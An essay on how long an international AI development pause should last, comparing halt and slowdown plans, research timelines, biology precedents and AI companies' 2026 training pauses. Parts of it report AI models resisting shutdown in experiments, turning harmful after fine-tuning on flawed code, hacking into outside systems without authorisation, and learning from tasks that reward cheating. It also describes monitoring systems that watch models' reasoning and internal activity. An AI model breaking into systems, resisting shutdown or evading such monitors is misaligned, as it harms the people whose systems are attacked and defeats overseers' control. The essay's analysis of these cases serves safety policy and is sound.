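Plan A's main text lists three dangers of going too slowly: the deal may fail, a covert project may succeed, or technology may make the deal unenforceable. Scott Alexander, speaking for himself, adds a fourth danger, that the world may suffer a catastrophe advanced AI might have prevented, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or mirror life (bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognise). As alignment research continues, the danger from AI falls while the accumulated danger from everything else rises, and at some point further delay does more harm than good. He thinks that point is decades but not centuries away.

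The best-known estimates suggest this pressure is fairly weak over 20 years. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Spread evenly over the century, these risks add up to about 0.7 percentage points every 20 years. Ord gave AI a 1 in 10 chance, so on this measure a 20-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by even one percentage point. Smaller disasters matter too, since a war between the United States and China would probably end the pause without threatening human survival.

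The benefits that people would miss during a pause are a larger loss, at least for those alive today. About 60 million people die each year, and a successful superintelligence might prevent all of those deaths. If it would, but building it now carries a 10% risk of killing all 8.2 billion people, going ahead would kill 820 million on average, about as many as would die during a 14-year pause. A longer pause would therefore lose more lives than it saved, even if it removed the whole risk. At a 50% risk, the break-even length would be many decades.

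The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Counting only the interests of existing people, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tests, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Plan A follows the same order but with a longer pause.

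Counting future generations can justify a far longer pause. Bostrom himself calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, if the goal is to maximise the total welfare of everyone who might ever live, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. So two people who agree about every risk can still disagree about the right length by a factor of a million. A government is unlikely to adopt either extreme, but voters who are ill or old will have strong reasons to prefer the one that counts only people alive today.

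Plans also differ in how much people give up during the wait. Alexander argues that Plan A could lead to a cure for cancer by 2035, because top-expert AI systems would be working on medicine throughout the pause. If he is right, the plan would avoid many of the deaths that delaying medical progress would cause. A halt gives up most of those advances, so it would have to reduce risk much more to justify its length.

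### Use the time early, or keep the rule simple

The dispute between Plan A and Plan S is largely about how to use a pause that may end without warning. Lifland prefers Plan A mainly because it produces results sooner. If the deal collapsed after three years, a halt would have gained as much time as Plan A but much less useful work from AI systems. He also suspects a halt would fail sooner, because better AI could provide the technology to stabilise a deal, though he acknowledges AI progress could be destabilising in other ways.

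Supporters of a halt value its simpler rule. They also want several years in which people come to treat training a new AI as dangerous, so that companies lose their momentum. One supporter adds that today's level is an obvious limit for governments to defend, and that Plan A exceeds it. Supporters cite human cloning as evidence that a halt can last, but cloning is easier to halt than AI because it offers no military advantage and little profit.

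Some advocates of a long halt also think public opinion favours them. In a discussion of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one commenter argued that recent political momentum favoured Plan S and that campaigners should use it. The reply was that no ban on AI progress can last for millennia, and that the world would face the same choice again when it ended. But to be useful, a halt only has to last until the research is done.

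Suppose Plan A needs 10 years and has a 20% chance of a fatal misjudgement about scaling, while Plan S needs 20 years and has a 5% chance. If the deal has the same yearly risk of breaking down under both plans, and the research always succeeds on time, Plan S does better only when that risk is below about 1.7%. A deal with a 1.7% yearly risk would last nearly 60 years on average, which is about the age of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Lifland's estimate implies a risk about five times as high.

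The inputs are invented, and changing them can reverse the result. Anyone who thinks a misjudgement under Plan A is close to certain should prefer even a fragile halt, which is roughly the position of MIRI's researchers. Lifland agrees that the answer depends on how durable the halt is. If the risk of decline were very low, he would consider the two plans close in value, with Plan S potentially better.

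### When a failed deal leaves more behind

Davidson disputes the example's assumption that every failed deal is equally bad. He compares Plan A to a city that keeps a fire outside its gates while filling its streets with dry tinder. Under the plan, software progress largely pauses from about 2030, but the world keeps building data centres. On his reading, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

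The team assumes that ten times the computing power gives five times the speed. On that rule, an intelligence explosion that began in 2033 would be 25 times faster than one that began in 2030, and one that began in 2040 would be about 600 times faster. What would have taken a year in the 2030 explosion would take two weeks in the 2033 one and about 14 hours in the 2040 one. Published techniques that companies could not legally use would also accumulate, and a cheat could start using them immediately. With so much to gain from moving first, a government might break the deal merely because it feared that another was about to.

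Davidson thinks this matters a great deal to someone who puts the risk of catastrophe without a deal at 10% and expects a chip shortage to prevent an explosion altogether, but less to someone who already regards catastrophe as nearly certain without a deal. For the first person, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to avoid, and each further year of the pause would make a failure worse.

One reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* replied that research needs time as well as computing power. If an experiment takes a week, more chips won't produce the result sooner. This is a good correction to the most extreme estimate, that an explosion in 2040 would take 14 hours. If 5% of the original year was spent waiting on experiments, the explosion would take about 19 days, which is still too short for two governments to negotiate. Another reply is that the danger depends more on how much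 people know about alignment when the explosion begins than on how fast it goes. That helps Plan A only if the research done before the pause collapsed was successful and correct.

The plan's safeguard against a breakdown is mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's, and chips would stop working without regular permission from the rival government. If the deal failed, both countries would lose the compute they could otherwise use to race ahead.

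Davidson has three doubts about this. The victim might not detect a violation within days, might not be able to destroy the data centres quickly enough, and might choose not to. The last worries him most. In a nuclear stand-off, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. Here the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a cheat, since it would lose its own data centres in return. The government would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could rebuild the cheat's data centres, and by the mid-2030s these would make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because each country would be left with only the older chips it had kept in storage, and China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to about a tenth.

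The threat could also make the deal less stable. Friedman warns that leaving such assets exposed makes a pre-emptive strike more likely, as well as rapid destruction after a false alarm. The critic of the plan's dispute procedures adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but the sign of an AI breakout might be a disagreement among experts. A country whose economy depended less on AI might trigger the destruction to weaken its rival.

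Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall, but suggests raising AI capability through software instead of hardware. Governments would stop building data centres and chip factories, and let software improve slowly. This would leave less hardware to fuel rapid AI progress if the pause broke down, but better software leaks to covert projects more easily than chips do, and the AI's reasoning might be harder to read. He leans towards starting this way because it keeps more options open. Governments could add chips later, but would be very reluctant to demolish trillions of dollars' worth of data centres once they had built them.

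This order seems better for a drafter who expects the deal to be fragile. It gives up some of the early research that Lifland wants, but people are more likely to survive if the deal fails. The case for building first depends on the threat of destruction being credible, and nobody can test that until someone cheats.

### Matching the research to the pause

The last table compares how long each research programme would take with the chance that a pause would still be sound when the work was finished. The constant-risk column extends Lifland's five-year estimate, and the falling-risk column combines that estimate with the 48% figure Friedman reports. The final column gives the yearly risk of decline at which the pause would have an even chance of lasting long enough. None of the columns accounts for covert projects, a breakthrough in algorithms or the chance that the research would fail.

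| Programme | Lead time from the start of the pause | Still sound, constant risk | Still sound, falling risk | Yearly risk for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems doing alignment research, as in Plan A | About 10 years | 36–42% | 52% | 6.7% |
| Alignment theory by ordinary researchers | 10 years on one optimist's guess | 36–42% | 52% | 6.7% |
| Science of intelligence and safe-by-design AI | Up to 20 years, including the diplomacy | 13–18% | 33–39% | 3.4% |
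| Genetically enhanced researchers, technology ready at once | 30–35 years | 3–8% | 17–29% | 2.0–2.3% |
| Genetically enhanced researchers, technology ready after 10 years | 40–45 years | 1–3% | 11–22% | 1.5–1.7% |
| Adult enhancement or whole brain emulation | No reliable estimate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

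## Judging whether extra time would produce alignment results

A pause could run its full term without anyone learning how to align a superintelligence. Everyone who proposes a long pause expects the extra years to bring progress, whichever research they favour. Critics of this expectation most often argue that a halt would deprive researchers of the new models they learn from.

### Do researchers need stronger models?

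Nora Belrose, then at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, made an early version of this argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Engineers normally learn from failures. Belrose argued that a pause would prevent this because alignment researchers could only work with models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She also thought alignment and capability research were almost inseparable, since methods such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers seem to advance both.

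Belrose's evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, which she called the last "pause". Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose model to study, so they worked on theory and ran a few toy experiments. She thinks they achieved very little and spread several misleading ideas, and MIRI's record in those years partly supports her view. She expected a new pause to bring another period of little progress, in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

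The comparison is weaker for a halt that starts now. Before 2020 the field was tiny and had almost nothing to experiment on, whereas researchers today would still have dozens of large models to study. Belrose points out that developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. She offers this as a reason for optimism about alignment, but it is equally true of the models researchers would keep during a halt.

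Recent events support another part of her argument. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, then restored access. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release audits did not detect the severe misalignment behind its models' break-ins at other organisations. If governments had halted development at GPT-4, researchers would probably have seen few of these faults.

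A halt would also leave researchers unsure whether their methods would work on later models. If a safety method has a 75% chance of carrying over from each generation of AI to the next, its chance of still working four generations later is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Researchers with access to each generation could find and repair failures, but during a halt they would have to wait until development resumed. A pause proposal should therefore allow time for retesting afterward, because some methods developed during the pause might fail on the first new models.

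Yudkowsky and Soares reply that researchers already have more than enough to study. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a page in the online supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that nobody knows exactly why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users. Nobody can fully explain why models flatter people to a harmful degree, or why some resist shutdown in experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares think such puzzles could occupy researchers for decades. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had already written in 2023, in *We're not ready*, that researchers could learn a huge amount from the models of that time.

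Yudkowsky and Soares also think current methods of building AI are a dead end for alignment, so they lose little if a halt prevents researchers from studying the next model of the same kind. Someone who hopes to make today's methods safe has more reason to want that model.

### What researchers have learned from existing models

Research on existing models has produced useful results quickly. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, then nine months old, began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code after they trained it on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. By June, researchers at OpenAI had traced much of the effect to a pattern inside the model associated with villainous characters, and they could reverse the effect by training the model on a few hundred good examples.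 Betley's team also found a weaker effect in a much smaller open model, so other researchers could study it without access to a frontier laboratory.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes similar results. In one study, researchers trained a model on examples of cheating in programming tests, with instructions that asked for the cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat. In another, they tried to train models to reason about a malicious task without being noticed, but monitoring both the reasoning and the output prevented this. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models in 2025, and Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to audit other models. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers reduced ten known faults, again in existing models.

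These findings make it seem unlikely that alignment researchers would run out of useful work within a few years of a halt. But they mostly explain or reduce faults that researchers had already seen, and the monitoring result applies only to current models. Nobody has used an existing model to reliably predict which new faults will appear in a much more capable one. A good test to run before a pause would be to study one generation of models, publish predictions about the next, and count how many came true.

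Some people would avoid the problem by slowing development instead of stopping it. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes spreading as much progress as the world saw in 2025 over five to ten years. It repeats a comparison between aligning future AI today and making jetliners safe when engineers have only turboprops. One commenter replied that nobody has made the turboprops safe yet either, and would hold AI at one level until experts broadly agreed that they understood the strongest existing systems before allowing more capable ones. Another commenter noted that governments could start with a complete halt and raise capability slowly later if research stalled.

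### Work that more people can't speed up

Some research goes faster when more people join it. A thousand testers can question a model in a thousand ways on the same day. Other research is serial, so one step has to finish before the next can begin. A theorist who needs a better definition of honesty can't prove anything useful about honesty until someone finds one.

In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares gives a simple model of the difference between alignment work that can be split among researchers and work that can't. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can divide 900 of these into separate five-year projects. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take one person 25 years, and adding colleagues can't shorten that time.

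| Researchers on the five-year projects | Researchers on the long problems | Years to finish the projects | Years to finish everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4 | 50 | 50 |
| 36 | 4 | 25 | 25 |
| 180 | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| 1,800 | 4 | 5 | 25 |

In this model, 40 competent researchers finish as soon as 4,000 would, so a government that doubled the budget in response to slow progress would not get results any sooner. A 25-year pause would be long enough to solve all four long problems, but a 20-year pause would end with all of them unsolved unless someone had started on them at least five years before it began.

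Extra people could still improve the odds of success. If one attempt at a long problem has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts works is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But the attempts would have to start together and follow different ideas. This is a good reason to fund many small theory groups at the beginning of a pause, including some whose ideas look unpromising.

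Soares doesn't claim his figures are realistic. He thinks work close to observing models' behaviour can easily be divided among researchers, while work that depends on having the right concepts has to be done more in sequence. In the worst case, a field may have to train a new generation on half-correct ideas before anyone sees what was wrong with them. Even 25 years seems fast to him for several rounds of this.

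One commenter objected that his examples come from mathematics and theory, while engineering can speed up greatly when a country puts more people on it, as in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a clearly specified engineering problem. The commenter added that researchers may need the results of work that can be divided among many people to find out which serial problems matter. A plan that funded only theory might therefore spend 25 years on the wrong four problems.

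Using AIs as researchers would change these figures in two ways that people often confuse. Running more copies speeds up work that can be split among them, while faster thinking also speeds up work that has to be done in sequence. At 100 times human speed, an AI could do 25 years of pure thinking in three months, though waiting for experiments and human checks would add to that time.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why huge numbers of AI researchers might achieve less than economic models predict. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once, but each run finishes sooner only with better technology, such as faster chips. Copies of one model also tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to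 advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

He is writing about research that makes AI more capable, but the limits should apply to alignment research too. He also proposes an experiment that pause planners could use. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, to find out when extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work. If a thousand agents did hardly better than a hundred on an alignment problem, a plan that relied on a billion agents would need more calendar time or better ways to coordinate them.

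### Whether later years are worth more or less

Researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first, so each added year may produce less than the one before. One commenter on Soares's post guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how to build general AI and reaching strong superintelligence was worth around 0.5–1% of the value of the future. On that view, extending that time from one year to two is worth as much as extending it from 10 years to 20.

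In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith estimates how much another year of delay must lower the risk from misaligned AI to be worthwhile. He assumes that other threats, such as engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, and that about 0.75% of people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would end both dangers, the reduction must be at least 0.1 percentage points for someone concerned mainly with humanity's long-term future, and at least 1 percentage point for someone concerned mainly with people alive today. Carlsmith thinks the easiest alignment research would meet this standard for at least several years, though perhaps not for decades.

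The two estimates can be combined by treating 1% of the future's value as equal to one percentage point of risk. If each doubling of the transition's length lowers risk by one point, an extra year is worth more than 0.1 points until the transition has lasted about 14 years. If each doubling lowers risk by half a point, that limit falls to about seven years. Replacing the 0.1 points with the death rate of 0.75%, while keeping one point per doubling, gives a limit of about two years. These limits rest on one commenter's guess, but they show that a pause of several decades is hard to justify for anyone who believes in steadily diminishing returns.

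The case for a pause lasting decades is stronger if humanity has to solve several problems and failing at any one would be disastrous. Suppose there are three unsolved problems: aligning AI, preventing its misuse, and stopping a small group from using it to seize power. Suppose also that each has a 50% chance of being solved in every ten-year period until it is solved, independently of the others.

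| Length of pause | Chance of solving any one problem | Chance of solving all three | Added by the last ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 13% | 13 points |
| 20 years | 75% | 42% | 30 points |
| 30 years | 88% | 67% | 25 points |
| 40 years | 94% | 82% | 15 points |

Returns on each problem diminish from the start. The first decade adds 50 percentage points to the chance of solving it, and the second adds only 25. For the chance of solving all three, each year adds more than the one before until about year 16, and less after that. The second decade adds more than twice as much to this chance as the first.

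This result depends on the starting point. If researchers already had a two-thirds chance of having solved each problem, each extra year would raise the chance of solving all three by less than the year before, right from the start. The result also assumes the problems are separate. If one discovery would solve all three, the chance of complete success would be the same as for a single problem, and the first decade would again be the most valuable.

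Later years could also be more productive because enhanced researchers would arrive only after decades, and because governments might come to understand the dangers well enough to make much better decisions. But a plan that depends on rising returns loses more if the deal collapses early. In the example, a deal that failed in year 10 would have achieved less than a third of what it would have by year 20.

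### Two research pauses in biology

Biologists have stopped promising research for safety reasons before, though never for decades. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading American scientists asked researchers worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread. The pause was voluntary and lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

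The scientists at Asilomar met to agree on how to proceed. They matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment and continued to rule out the most dangerous ones. They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in June 1976. It began to relax them a few years later, as experience and new experiments suggested that the risks were lower than people had feared.

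The pause therefore produced rules within months, but much of the evidence about the danger came after research resumed. This fits Belrose's view that people learn by experimenting. The precedent is less reassuring for superintelligence, because the biologists could begin with weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories and tighten the rules if something went wrong. The danger they suspected also turned out to be small, so their success is little evidence of how a pause would work if the danger were real and hard to remove.

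The second pause lasted much longer. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The order initially affected 21 projects, but officials later allowed ten to continue. The government wanted time to assess the risks and benefits and write a policy for funding such research.

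The federal pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted just over three years. A consultancy carried out a long risk assessment, an advisory board made recommendations in 2016, and the government lifted the pause in December 2017 when it adopted a new review process. The consultants could compare the risks of different experiments, but they did not have good enough data on human error in laboratories to estimate the absolute risk. Scientists kept arguing about whether the research was worth doing at all, and in May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work.

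The three-year pause produced a procedure for judging experiments but did not settle how dangerous they were. This is discouraging for plans that depend on expert consensus to end an AI pause. However, the government was not trying to make the experiments safe through new science, and it paused only its own funding for a few projects. A long AI pause would have a far larger research programme behind it, but it would also face much stronger commercial and military pressure to end.

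### What AI companies did with their pauses in 2026

AI companies' own pauses are closer in subject but far shorter. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff used the time to strengthen the computer environments where models train, attack those environments to find weaknesses, and extend their monitoring.

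The new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. It is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes, and uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence about alignment from smaller ones. The company wrote that the security work had come at "great cost" and had delayed its research. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing power needed to investigate the attack alone cost $4 million to $15 million.

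Anthropic used its pauses in much the same way. It published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) after three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and a fourth during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. The company told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026) that it had paused some training environments to install real-time monitoring and improve their isolation. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and assigned some of the researchers who train its models to safeguard and security work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work.

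These transfers began in early April, before the company disclosed the incidents, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. They took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and renewed efforts to remove training tasks that reward misconduct. It says such misconduct gets harder to monitor and prevent as models advance, and calls the problem "unsettled science".

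The companies mostly gained better containment, which was sensible after a series of break-ins. Their experience doesn't show whether a longer pause would produce new understanding of alignment, because a few weeks is too short to test a theory or train a new generation of researchers, and the companies still had to consider their rivals. But the first months of a long pause may also go largely to security, so a government planning one should fund that work separately. Otherwise, its alignment researchers may end up doing it.

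Some critics worry that containment could make alignment harder. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation with antra, a contributor to Anima Labs, who argues that a pause built around controlling AIs would encourage them to see humans as adversaries. Antra thinks AIs rarely abandon such a view, so alignment methods that might have worked would fail. Belrose had a similar concern about pushing models too hard in training to resist manipulation. Neither gives strong evidence for this, but researchers could test it by training existing models under different rules and comparing how they treat their supervisors.

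### A slower pace and a wider range of research

Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute and co-founder of the alignment research non-profit Resolution, wants governments to slow AI down now and researchers to try many more approaches. He expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years but accepts that it could take 10–20. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he said that the leading companies' safety plans might work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

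Irving expects AI to behave differently once it becomes more capable than its human supervisors, and all the available evidence comes from before that point. He recalls that the team behind Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, trained it to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving thinks the move to superintelligence could be a much larger change than the move from factual questions to poetry.

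This partly answers the complaint about access to stronger models. Even a researcher with the best available model can study only systems weaker than superintelligence. Irving would add mathematical models and small experiments designed to reproduce the problems that arise above human level. For example, researchers could have a weak AI supervise a stronger one on questions whose answers the researchers know, and see what the supervisor misses. Resolution also hopes to automate much of its theoretical work by having AI systems propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs.

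Irving doesn't think such research has to prove a system safe to be useful. It might show that one family of training methods works and another fails, so companies could abandon the second. A pause of a few months could also let developers use safer methods that they would otherwise reject for being two to ten times slower. Irving has an interest in this argument because his organisation does the research he recommends. Still, a varied programme makes sense when nobody knows which approach will work, particularly if some problems have to be solved in sequential steps and work on them must start early.

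Carlsmith also supports both restraint and technical research. He disagrees with campaigners who would give up alignment work to concentrate on a ban, because he thinks the work could help with or without a pause. He would prefer that governments decide at each new level of capability whether another step is worth its risks, taking into account how quickly safety research is still advancing, rather than treat the pause as a single period that ends when someone solves alignment.

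### Problems other than alignment

Some people want the extra time for much more than alignment. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* lists problems that could ruin the future even if AI did what its developers intended, including misuse, permanent mass unemployment, the gradual loss of human influence, animal and AI welfare, and serious moral error. The essay compares some of them to philosophical questions that have seen little progress in 300 years, and predicts no meaningful progress on these problems in the next ten years.

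The essay concludes that a pause is the best answer available, but with doubts. AI companies mostly ignore these problems, so they are unlikely to solve them without outside pressure. But most people care little about the welfare of AIs or wild animals, and another 20 years might not change that. An aligned superintelligence might even handle such questions better than humans would. Solving them in theory may also not be enough. Factory farming continues even though, according to the essay, nearly all moral philosophers agree it is wrong.

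One commenter thought most of the listed problems were governance problems that people could solve, except for moral error and the philosophical side of AI welfare. Another noted that several companies and governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists to work on the problems, but none had. A pause alone would not change that. Suppose alignment and misuse each had a 94% chance of being solved after 40 years, but a third essential problem stayed at 10% because nobody worked on it. The chance of solving all three would then be about 9%.

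Drafters of a pause proposal have to decide which problems governments must solve before superintelligence and which can safely wait. Preventing a small group from seizing power probably has to happen before superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence that obeyed the group could make the group's rule permanent. A full theory of animal welfare could perhaps wait, provided nobody gave the AI values that couldn't be corrected later. Each problem that can't wait needs its own researchers and budget from the start, because it can delay the end of the pause as much as alignment can.
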